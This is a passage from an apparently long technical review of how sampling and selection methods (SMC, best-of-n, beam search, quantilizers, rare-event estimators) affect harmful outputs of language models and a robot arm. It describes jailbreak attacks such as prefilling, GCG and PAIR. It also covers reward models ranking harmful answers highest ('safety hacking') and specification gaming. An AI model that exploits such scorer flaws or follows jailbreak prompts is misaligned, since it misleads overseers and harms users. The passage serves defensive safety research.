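| Toxic text | 1.86 | 1.44 | 6.7 | 56,727 |
| Chat answers (LLaDA-8B) | 6.77 | 3.86 | 55.0 | 67,940 |
| DNA design | 2.78 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 1,716 |
| Protein design | 109.16 | 2.04 | 6.0 | 202 |

Protein design breaks even soonest because its scorer must predict how each protein folds, which is slow. A safety filter that uses a small classifier is closer to the first row, while one that uses a large judge model with lengthy reasoning may be closer to the last. A busy chatbot would quickly generate more than 68,000 samples, but a developer who changes the definition of harm has to retrain the twist.

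The weights remained uneven even after training. In the toxic-text task, the effective sample size averaged 7% to 25% of the number of particles, depending on the stage of generation, and the algorithm resampled at 92% of steps.

Training can also replace the particles with an amortised sampler, a network that learns to draw directly from the target in a single run. *Reinforced Sequential Monte Carlo for Amortised Sampling* (Choi, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a sampler may never reach the target, because the network is too small or because training has settled on a few kinds of output. SMC, by contrast, gets closer and closer to the target as particles are added.

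Choi and colleagues therefore combine the trained sampler with SMC. The sampler serves as SMC's proposal, its value functions serve as twists, and the samples SMC produces become training data for the sampler. The training loss measures how far the logarithms of the particles' weights are from a common value. When the loss reaches zero, all the weights are equal and SMC no longer needs to resample. The method improved accuracy on artificial distributions and on the shapes of a small molecule, but they did not try it on language models.

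### Training against a sampler of bad outputs

RePULSe, introduced by Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, uses an amortised sampler to make the model itself safer. It addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces it. This happens less often as the model improves. If one output in 10,000 is bad, sampling one answer to each of 20,000 prompts yields about two bad examples. A second model that produced bad outputs a tenth of the time would yield about 2,000.

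RePULSe trains such a second model alongside the first, using a version of the contrastive twist loss. Its target is the first model's current distribution multiplied by exp(−r/β), which favours outputs with low reward r that the first model is still fairly likely to write. Importance weights correct for the second model's inaccuracies. Each update to the first model then minimizes

−(average reward of its own samples) + α · (average log-probability it gives to the bad samples)

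where α sets how strongly training pushes down the bad samples. Every update needs samples from both models and so takes about twice the computation. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave all methods the same number of samples, which left RePULSe with half as many updates.

In a toy test, DistilGPT2 continued "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which is short enough to calculate the exact probability of a word from a list made up mostly of swear words. Standard reinforcement learning quickly reduced this probability, then lowered it little further. With RePULSe, the probability kept falling and ended much lower, at almost the same average reward.

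The larger tests used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with answers of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts mixed ordinary requests with adversarial ones. An output counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold that Zhao and colleagues chose by reading examples. On new prompts, RePULSe had a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs, although with the smaller model the advantage appeared only when that rate was low. Zhao and colleagues used the same reward model to guide training and to identify bad outputs, so these results don't show whether an independent judge would also have found fewer harmful answers.

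Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to append to a model's prompt to make it misbehave. An attack succeeded if at least one of 1,000 answers fell below the threshold. Fewer attacks succeeded against models trained with RePULSe, but the test covered only ten prompts.

The extra computation per update was worthwhile because the models were close to the end of their useful training. A weaker penalty for drifting from the original model left more to learn. In that setting, RePULSe could still outperform other methods trained for the same number of passes over the data, but it did much worse than those methods when they were trained for twice as many passes. The second model may also have too little to learn from if the model being trained produces very few bad outputs at the start. If the second model does learn well,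 it generates harmful text, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable one could do serious damage if someone leaked or stole it.

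## Have these methods made model outputs safer in tests?

Selection has made harmful outputs less common in tests, but how much depends on the attack and on who judges the result. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how different ways of choosing a model's text affected harm, without changing the model's weights. Two centred on best-of-n, two on beam search, and one on redrawing a text claim by claim. None ran SMC, so the case for SMC as a safety control is still indirect.

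### Search under a jailbreak attack

A prefilling attack writes the first words of the model's answer. For example, the attacker might ask how to distribute pirated films and make the answer begin "Step 1: Prepare the content:". A model that would otherwise refuse often continues from there. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this attack on Llama 3 8B, forcing the first ten tokens and letting the model write up to 32 more. The scorer was Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier of harmful text. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that still got a harmful answer, when every defence had the same compute budget.

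| Defence | Ai2 Refusals prompts | HEx-PHI prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Beam search and tree search do well in mathematics, but both did worse than best-of-n here. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to how often the scorer is called. Best-of-n calls it once per answer, while beam search calls it for every candidate next token. When they let beam search consider four continuations of each text instead of two, attack success fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, but computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. Looking two steps ahead in tree search only reduced attack success from 90.6% to 87.5%. They ran these trials on a tenth of the HEx-PHI prompts, and all four rates are multiples of 1/32, so the tree search improvement was probably a single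 prompt.

Saffron-1 is beam search with a scorer that needs less compute because it rates every possible next token in one call, much like the twist functions of Zhao and colleagues. To train it, Qiu and colleagues took existing conversations and had Llama Guard score the text up to and including each token, which gave 4 million scores. The new scorer reads the text before a token and learns to predict Llama Guard's score with the token added. Its ratings of tokens that never occur in the training data are arbitrary, so the search forbids those tokens. They include non-English tokens, so the ban would handicap answers in other languages.

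Saffron-1 needed 60 trillion operations to bring attack success down to about 40%, which is still high, and the best competing method needed 190 trillion. The rate fell steadily as the search widened, from 49.7% with 16 texts to 33.6% with 64. This suggests that many failures came from a lack of safe candidates rather than from a scorer that approved harmful ones. The methods in this comparison always returned one of their candidates, but a deployed filter could return a fixed refusal when it finds no safe candidate, with almost no extra computation.

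The evidence on usefulness is limited. Qiu and colleagues report replies to harmful prompts that varied more than those of a retrained model, which began 77% of its replies with the same refusal. Variety in refusals does not measure how well the system answers harmless questions.

### Best-of-n with and without a safety scorer

Chittepu and colleagues, who rank candidates by helpfulness minus λ times harm, tested 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on 1,024 prompts from a safety dataset, without jailbreaks. They found λ by binary search, which works because the expected harm of the exponential target distribution never increases as λ rises. Best-of-n only approximates that target, but the same λ also worked for best-of-n in their tests. Smaller values led to outputs that exceeded the harm limit, while larger values reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

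Among the methods that don't retrain the model, best-of-n with this λ best balanced helpfulness against harm. Safe-RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under a similar harm limit, did better. The methods that steer each token did poorly on helpfulness. The strongest of them, CD-Q, trains a value function on partial texts, while the weakest judge partial texts with scores meant for complete answers.

The measured safety gain depends on which model judges the answers. On Llama, separate reward and cost models found a large drop in harm as λ rose from 0 to its chosen value of 0.6, but GPT-4o-mini, which rated the same answers from 1 to 10, found almost no change. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a single impression of quality, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the reward and cost models. That may be right,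 but the reward and cost models come from the research group that produced the scorers' training data, so these models could make the same mistakes as the scorers.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, chose among sampled answers without using a safety scorer. They studied models fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning about safety rules. When such a model answered unsafely, its internal activations tended to stay close to those of the same model before fine-tuning. So they drew eight answers, ran each through both versions of the model, and picked the one on which the two versions' activations differed most. This method requires the weights of both versions.

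The next table averages over 42 configurations, from seven teacher models and six students. The figures are changes relative to drawing one answer, so a 35% reduction would lower an attack success rate from 40% to 26%. The first three columns of figures are for jailbreak benchmarks, where lower is safer. GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge) measure usefulness.

| Rule for choosing among eight answers | DAN | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | GSM8K | MMLU |
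|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Model's own certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Difference in token probabilities | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
| Difference in activations | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |

Choosing the answer the model was most certain of helped with mathematics but made jailbreaks much more successful, while the activation rule made them less successful. The latter result is more convincing than most because the judge, Llama Guard, played no part in choosing the answers. Losing a ninth of the MMLU score is a lot for a filter that runs on every request, though Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss of usefulness minimal.

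The rule also helped little on ordinary instruction-tuned models, where it reduced attack success by at most 2.3%. It barely helped against PAIR, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure. Against one fine-tuned model, PAIR succeeded 68% of the time with a single draw and 66% with best-of-eight. Against another, it succeeded 18% of the time in both cases.

### Checks while the text is being written

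*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) limits the harm in each answer rather than the average across answers, so harmless answers can't make up for a very harmful one. Its method, InferenceGuard, gives every answer a harm budget and subtracts a harm score for each new piece of text. If the budget is 10 and three successive pieces score 3, 4 and 5, the remainder falls to 7, then 3, then −2. Once the remainder is below zero, the answer gets a penalty so large that any answer within budget ranks above it.

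InferenceGuard uses this rule in a beam search over blocks of tokens. A small network uses the model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the budget and how good it will be. If every candidate block fails, the search bans the tokens it tried at those positions, which pushes the text away from what the model would normally write.

Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this problem stays within budget with probability one, provided that some policy can. The theorem covers only harm that the cost model detects, so a harmful sentence that it scores as zero cost doesn't count against the budget. The theorem also assumes a perfect optimiser, whereas InferenceGuard's search tries a limited number of blocks. The search kept only 91.04% of answers within budget on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which did. These figures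 come from the same cost model that guided the search. InferenceGuard beat versions of best-of-n and ordinary beam search that used the same budget rule, but Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

Claim-based stream decoding, from *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), works on a single text. The algorithm pauses when a sentence or line is likely to end, and a guardrail classifier scores the text so far. If the text looks unsafe, the algorithm deletes the latest claim and has the model write another. If it gets stuck, it adds noise to the model's stored intermediate results to prompt different text.

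Kang and colleagues attacked Llama models by adding optimised strings of tokens to harmful requests. Claim-by-claim redrawing had a lower average risk than best-of-10 and was faster, taking about 7 seconds per answer, or under 5 when the guardrail kept its own cache, compared with over 40 for best-of-10. Here too, "risk" is a guardrail's estimated probability that the text is unsafe, so the results leave out any harm that the guardrail misses.

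Their certificate turns the average risk on a set of test prompts into an upper limit for new prompts of the same kind. For example, an average of 5% over 500 answers gives a limit just under 8%, with 95% confidence. This limit also doesn't cover an attacker who changes tactics, because the new prompts are then of a different kind.

Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that redrawing reproduces the target distribution exactly if an unsafe opening always makes the whole text unsafe. The two-step agent seems to be a counterexample. The opening "look for a workaround" is not unsafe by itself, so the guardrail keeps it and the algorithm redraws only the endings. As a result, 30% of the safe plans begin with a workaround, compared with 8.7% in the target distribution.

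### Which method is safest for the same compute?

None of these studies compares rejection sampling, best-of-n and SMC on harm at equal compute. They also conflict on whether it is better to check text during or after writing. Best-of-n beat beam search in Qiu and colleagues' tests but lost to stepwise methods in the other two comparisons. The compute needed for scoring probably explains much of this difference. Beam search did badly when it called a 1-billion-parameter classifier for every candidate token, whereas the stepwise methods that won used a tiny network or called a classifier once per claim. Claim-by-claim redrawing could also keep trying until a claim passed, while best-of-10 stopped after ten samples.

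SMC would need far fewer scorer calls than token-level beam search. For 16 answers of 32 tokens, best-of-n makes 16 calls, SMC that resamples every eight tokens makes 64, and beam search that considers four next tokens for each of 16 texts makes 2,048. Beam search's poor results are therefore little evidence of how SMC would perform.

It is harder to guess whether SMC would beat best-of-n. SMC has an advantage when a text needs several unlikely steps in a row. Breaking off a harmful answer may take only one unlikely step, such as writing "I can't help with that", because the model tends to keep refusing afterwards. Sixteen independent drafts are about as likely to include that step as 16 particles are. SMC should help more when a model must avoid harmful content at many points in a long text, but none of the five studies isolates that case. With the same scorer and cap, rejection sampling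 should match best-of-n on harmful prompts and use less compute on harmless ones, and it could also refuse.

### Measuring harm that is too rare to see

Better filters are harder to test because their failures are rarer. If none of 10,000 test answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). ChatGPT reportedly receives 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that happens once in a million answers would happen 2,500 times daily.

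Particle methods can estimate such rates by splitting one tiny probability into a product of larger ones:

P(severe) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(severe | last level)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives overlong answers of 20,000 tokens or more. They sent it 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of its answers exceeded 878 tokens. They then made small changes to the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes that still produced more than 878 tokens, until they had a new set of 1,000. The longest tenth of this set exceeded 1,719 tokens, which became the cutoff for the next set. The longest tenth of that set exceeded 8,118 tokens, and with this as the cutoff, 33.5% of the last set reached 20,000. Multiplying these fractions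 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335) gives an estimate of about 1 in 3,000 random prompts. The process took 3,700 queries, and sending that many random prompts would have found about one such answer.

That figure applies to strings of 40 tokens picked at random from a small model's vocabulary, not to real users' requests. Some of Eshra and colleagues' estimates changed by up to a factor of 100 with a different small model.

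### Weighted Ensemble sampling

The same idea works for a fixed prompt when the randomness is in the model's answer. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many partial texts in parallel and sort them into bins at regular checkpoints. They then give each bin about the same number of texts, even if its total probability is very small.

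Suppose ten texts start with a weight of 0.1 each, and at the first checkpoint nine look benign and one looks suspicious. The algorithm continues five texts from each bin. Each benign text now weighs 0.9/5 = 0.18, and each copy of the suspicious one weighs 0.1/5 = 0.02. By the next checkpoint, one of those copies has turned openly hostile. The algorithm makes four copies of it, each with a weight of 0.005, and divides the other six places between the remaining bins. If two of the four end in harm, the estimated probability is 2 × 0.005 = 1%. An estimate from ten independent answers could only have been a multiple of 10%.

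The estimate is right on average no matter how the texts are grouped into bins, because copying and dropping texts never changes a bin's total weight. Good bins make the estimate vary less from run to run. A safety score is not very informative for the first few words of a story, so Liu and colleagues first group texts by the model's internal activations and switch to the score later.

The test used toxic stories from a 33-million-parameter model, in 40 runs of 14,336 samples each. About a million direct samples from one prompt had given an estimated true rate of 1.24 toxic stories in 100,000. The direct-sampling row below is calculated from that rate.

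| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that returned zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| SMC with a learned twist | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

The spread between runs is more informative than how close the averages come to 1.24, which Liu and colleagues stress. That reference value rests on only 13 toxic stories and could easily be off by a quarter. Weighted Ensemble with activations needs slightly less than half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision. This reduction is real but modest, and a single run can still be badly wrong. SMC with a learned twist was less precise than direct sampling here, although it seldom missed the event altogether.

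In tests with jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples per run, Weighted Ensemble had an advantage over direct sampling only where harmful answers were rarest. On a prompt about illegal goods, where 0.25% of answers were harmful, it estimated 0.31% with a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, less than half of what direct sampling would give. SMC with a learned twist estimated a rate of zero in all five runs. On two prompts with rates of 2.6% and 3.8%, Weighted Ensemble's estimates were no steadier than direct sampling's would have been.

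Weighted Ensemble samples can also be reused when the definition of toxicity changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold in another story test, the true rate of toxic stories rose to 28.9 in 100,000. The old Weighted Ensemble samples gave an estimate of 28.5, while those from the twisted SMC run gave 11.3 because the twist had steered that run towards stories that were toxic under the old definition.

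An estimate of zero is the most dangerous mistake in this work because it suggests that the model is safe. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure of error that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates. On small models, their splitting method often did best when both mistakes were penalised equally. Another method, which tends to overestimate, did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, so it may be a reasonable choice for a safety audit.

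### Changing the model to find its failures

Weighted Ensemble draws every token from the original model. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event often, then corrects for the alteration by reweighting, as SMC does when its proposal differs from the base model.

This works for much rarer events. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, Yang and colleagues report an average efficiency gain of more than 800 times over direct sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Their larger model had 2.6 billion parameters. They chose events whose probability they could verify independently, such as the appearance of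 particular tokens. Harm in a long agent trajectory is much harder to define and check.

The altered copy can also miss a way of failing. Suppose an agent could delete a database by two different routes, each with a probability of one in a million, and the copy was trained to take only the first. The estimate would then be about one in a million instead of two in a million, and the error could not be detected from the samples. Weighted Ensemble can also miss the second route in any one run, but its average over many runs is correct.

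Neither method can correct errors in the classifier that labels answers as harmful. If the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers, and only one answer in a million is harmful, even a perfect estimate of the flag rate will be about 100 times the true rate of harm. People then have to read the flagged answers to find out how many are harmful.

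## Can more sampling make the result less safe?

If a system picks at random among the outputs that pass a safety check, drawing more candidates doesn't change the harmful share of what it returns. But developers usually want the most helpful of the approved outputs, so many systems rank them with a second model. More sampling can then raise the harmful share, in the worst case to almost 100%.

### A safety filter followed by a reward model

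*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a common two-stage procedure. The model writes n independent answers, a safety model discards those that score below a threshold, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. If no answer passes, the system abstains. The paper calls it safety hacking when the system returns a harmful answer that passed the safety model. This can happen with ordinary random samples, without an attacker.

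They separate two causes, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the harmful output that the filter admits. Amplification is the further increase in harm when the reward model ranks those harmful answers above the safe ones. The safety score isn't used after the first stage, so an answer that barely passed the filter gets no penalty relative to one that is plainly harmless. Chittepu and colleagues' ranking subtracts a multiple of the harm score from the reward, so safety still affects which answer is chosen.

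In the agent example, the filter approves one harmful plan in ten, so a single draw is both harmful and approved with probability 0.031. Suppose the reward model rates every harmful plan slightly above every safe one, perhaps because a workaround finishes the task sooner. The system then returns a harmful plan whenever at least one of its n drafts is harmful and approved. If e is the probability of such a draft, this happens with probability

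1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.031, that is 3.1% for one draft, 27% for ten and 96% for a hundred.

Wachi and colleagues use the same formula to show that a low average error offers little protection. In their example, the model has two possible outputs, and both pass the filter. The harmful one has probability e and a slightly higher reward. If e is one in a thousand, the safety model's root-mean-square error is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reward model's error can be even smaller, because best-of-n picks the output with the highest reward, however small the margin. Yet with 3,000 draws, the system returns the harmful output 95% of the time.

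### Why the highest rewards matter most

A real reward model will rate some harmful answers above the safe ones and some below, so the result depends on the very top of the ranking. For a reward level t, let A(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, approved and rewarded above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for a harmful answer. The system is certain to return a harmful answer if no safe approved answer exceeds t and at least one harmful approved answer does. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

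(1 − A(t))ⁿ − (1 − A(t) − B(t))ⁿ

With A(t) = 0.001, B(t) = 0.02 and 100 draws, this is 78%. With 10,000 draws, about ten safe answers would exceed the same level, and the formula's lower bound would be close to zero, though a higher level might still separate the two groups. Wachi and colleagues prove that safety hacking becomes certain as n grows if t can be raised along with n so that n · A(t) shrinks to zero while n · B(t) grows without limit. Roughly, this means that the most extreme rewards go almost entirely to harmful answers. The result holds however small the harmful group is, but a smaller group requires more draws. If the most extreme rewards go to safe answers instead, more sampling makes the system safer.

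The condition holds, for example, if the true rewards are bounded and the reward model's overestimates follow a normal curve at the upper end, with a wider spread for harmful answers than for safe ones. A wider spread seems plausible for answers unlike the reward model's training data, but it has to be measured for each reward model.

Wachi and colleagues illustrated the effect with a simulation. Each draw was safe and approved with probability 39%, harmful and approved with probability 1%, and otherwise rejected. Safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and harmful ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for harmful ones. The harmful share of the returned answers rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. With 8,192 draws, the highest estimated reward is typically 1.5 among the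 about 3,200 approved safe answers and 2.6 among the about 80 approved harmful ones.

Wachi and colleagues found that more sampling raised the harmful share only when the harmful group's errors were wide. When both groups' errors had a standard deviation of 0.2, the harmful share fell to zero by n = 32. When the harmful group's standard deviation was 0.6, the share reached 70% at n = 8,192.

### The same effect in a language model

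For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 responses to each of 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the responses with a strict threshold. Two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, then ranked the same approved responses, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench benchmark labeled each one as harmful or not. The table shows the harmful share of the returned answers, excluding abstentions. The last two columns split the n = 256 figure by cause.

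| Reward model | n = 1 | n = 256 | No safe answer had passed | A harmful answer outranked the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The two rows use identical responses, filter decisions and harm labels, so the reversal must come from the ranking. Because the same filter gave both results, a filter's error rate is not enough to predict whether extra sampling will help or hurt. More draws gave harmful answers more chances to get past the filter under both rankings, so this alone cannot explain the rise under Beaver. Beaver's developers trained it to rate helpfulness and left harm to a separate model, which may be why it favours answers that comply with a harmful request.

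The Skywork result doesn't show that sampling with that model stays safe. Wachi and colleagues' condition concerns the most extreme rewards, and 256 responses per prompt provide little evidence about answers that occur once in a million draws. The labels are also uncertain. If the HarmBench classifier wrongly flags long, detailed answers and Beaver gives such answers high rewards, part of the rise is due to labelling errors.

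With ShieldGemma 2B as the filter and Beaver as the reward model, the harmful share rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8%. But abstentions, the fixed refusals that serve as a safety measure on the hardest prompts, fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, because at least one of 256 responses nearly always passes the filter. If abstentions count as safe, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from roughly 10% to roughly 15%.

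### Pessimistic sampling

Choosing at random among the approved answers avoids amplification but makes no use of the reward model. Pessimistic sampling, which Huang and colleagues introduced, is a compromise. It draws from the distribution

p(x) · max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β)

where r(x) is the estimated reward, β sets how cautious the method is, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers with a reward below λ drop out. Above λ, an answer's weight rises in proportion to its reward, whereas in the exponential target it would rise much faster. If R is the highest possible reward, no answer becomes more than (R − λ)/β times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

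In practice, the algorithm estimates λ from one batch of n answers and then uses rejection sampling on a second batch. Extra draws bring its output closer to a fixed distribution instead of shifting it further towards the highest-ranked answers. In best-of-n, n controls both how much computation the system uses and how strongly it optimizes the reward. Pessimistic sampling separates the two, so a developer can choose β for safety and then draw as many answers as the budget allows.

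Wachi and colleagues apply this method to the approved answers only, after capping the rewards. They also prove a limit that holds for any way of choosing among approved answers. Let κ be the harmful share of the approved answers before ranking. Let C be the factor by which the ranking raised an answer's probability, averaged over the answers that the system returns. The harmful share after ranking then differs from κ by at most

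√((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

For best-of-n without ties, C is about half the number of approved candidates, so as n grows the limit soon becomes too high to rule anything out. For pessimistic sampling, C has a ceiling that doesn't depend on n. In the simulation, κ was 2.5% and C was at most 5 when β was 1, so the harmful share could not exceed 34% however many answers the model wrote. The measured share was far lower, between 1.5% and 2.4%. With β = 0.02, which comes close to always taking the top answer, the measured share was 15% at n = 8,192.

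### Quantilizers

An older proposal, the quantilizer, limits concentration more simply. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, presented it at a workshop in 2016. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks possible actions by how useful they seem, then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. That distribution could describe what a human would be likely to do. Taylor was concerned with powerful systems that pursue an incomplete goal, such as a trading program that is told to make money and causes a market crash in the process.

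Restricting the choice to the top fraction q divides the probability of each remaining action by q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The expected harm from anything the ranking ignores is therefore at most 10 times its level in the base distribution when q is 0.1, and 100 times when q is 0.01. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected utility.

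A quantilizer for a language model draws n answers, ranks them by score and returns a random one from the best q · n. With 1,000 answers and q = 0.1, it picks from the top 100. Suppose one answer in a million has a hidden flaw that earns it a high score. The quantilizer returns such an answer at most once in 100,000 runs, whether the developer draws a thousand candidates or a million. Best-of-1,000 could do so once in 1,000 runs.

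Both remedies work only if harmful answers are rare before selection. On Wachi and colleagues' prompts, 9.1% of the approved answers were harmful, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could in principle return a harmful answer 91% of the time. Setting q to 1 removes the amplification but leaves the 9.1%, and only a better filter or a safer model can lower it. Cautious rules are also not always safer. With Skywork and 256 responses, pessimistic sampling returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for best-of-n, because it followed Skywork's ranking less closely and that ranking helped to avoid harmful answers.

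Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the benefits of an action that the ranking doesn't count. Without that limit, the average net harm of the base distribution can look small only because large uncounted benefits cancel out large uncounted harms. The quantilizer might then select actions that carry the harms without the benefits.

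Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the reward given to the system differed from the real goal. In one, a pinball program could collect points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations, and in all three tasks they did better on the real goal than programs trained to maximise the given reward. But imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilizing in two of the tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that a program trained on demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, so the guarantee may not apply.

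### Is best-of-n suboptimal?

Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n needs replacing. Huang and colleagues measure how far its average true reward falls short of that of a good comparison model. Their upper limit on the shortfall has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer, and another that grows in proportion to ε · √n, because more draws also turn up more overrated answers. Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base distribution. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n falls short by an amount of order ε^(2/3) on some problems, while pessimistic sampling guarantees a shortfall of at most order ε. If ε is 0.001, these are about 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants, but pessimistic sampling needs on the order of 1,000 draws instead of 100.

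Huang and colleagues found that best-of-n still matches the best possible rate if no answer is more than a modest number of times as likely under the comparison model as under the base model, but they consider this condition unrealistic for most language tasks. In tests on school mathematics, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of pessimistic sampling levelled off.

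Sriraman and Block replied in March 2026 that Huang and colleagues had measured the wrong thing, because reward models usually learn from comparisons and an average reward therefore means little. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by the win rate, or how often a judge would prefer the system's answer to one from the base model. They measure the reward model's error by how often it gets such comparisons wrong. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and pessimistic sampling can be arbitrarily worse. They add that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly gave better results than pessimistic sampling or needed fewer samples.

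The two theorems don't contradict each other, because they use different measures of success. The average matters more for safety. Suppose one answer in a thousand causes a loss of 1,000 units and the rest cause none. The average loss is one unit per answer, but the win rate changes by at most a tenth of a percentage point, because a harmful answer counts as only one lost comparison. Huang and colleagues use problems in which rare answers matter enormously to prove that best-of-n is suboptimal, and Sriraman and Block note that such cases hardly affect the win rate. Sriraman and Block's result is therefore a good reason to use best-of-n for choosing well-written answers, but a weak reason to use it for preventing rare and serious harm.

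Both sides agree that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing n answers and returning a random one from the top n/M, where the developer fixes M in advance. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, and they prove that its guarantee never weakens as n grows. But the best choice of M depends on how often the reward model is wrong.

### Robots that choose among actions

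*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, proposed n short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence and scored it for safety and progress, weighted equally. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps and then chose again. Khattar and colleagues built one of three errors into the predictions: noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in the positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly.

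The experiment covered 60 task cases, each run ten times per setting. A violation meant breaking at least one safety constraint, for example by touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand.

| Predictions used for scoring | Candidates | Task completed safely | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| With errors (average of three kinds) | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

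Overall, sampling more candidates did not make the robot less safe, but prediction errors prevented about four fifths of the possible reduction in violations. Violations did rise in some groups of tasks, which Khattar and colleagues chose after seeing the results. In the hardest human-safety tasks, when the predictions overstated the arm's response, violations rose from 10% of runs (5 of 50) at n = 30 to 18% (9 of 50) at n = 75.

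Their analysis of individual decisions is closer to the theory of Wachi and colleagues. They took saved decisions with noisy position estimates, removed every candidate that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, and picked the one with the most progress from the rest. This rule chose an action that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when there were five candidates and in 161 decisions when there were 75. Part of that increase may come from 268 decisions that they left out of the five-candidate count because no candidate had passed. But with the robot's normal scoring rule and the other two kinds of error, the number of unsafe choices that the simulator had predicted to be safe also rose, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. Total violations could still fall, presumably because having more candidates also helped the robot avoid the dangers that the simulator did predict.

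Violations fell slightly when the robot drew one of the 75 actions with a probability that rose exponentially with its score, instead of always taking the top one. At the best settings, they fell from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm was too weak, from 9.5% to 7.2% when it was too strong, and from 9.8% to 8.2% with noisy positions. Each kind of error needed a different setting, so a developer who didn't know the scorer's errors could not choose the right one in advance. Refitting the weights on safety and progress reduced violations when the simulated arm was too strong but increased them in the other two cases.

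### Selection at every step

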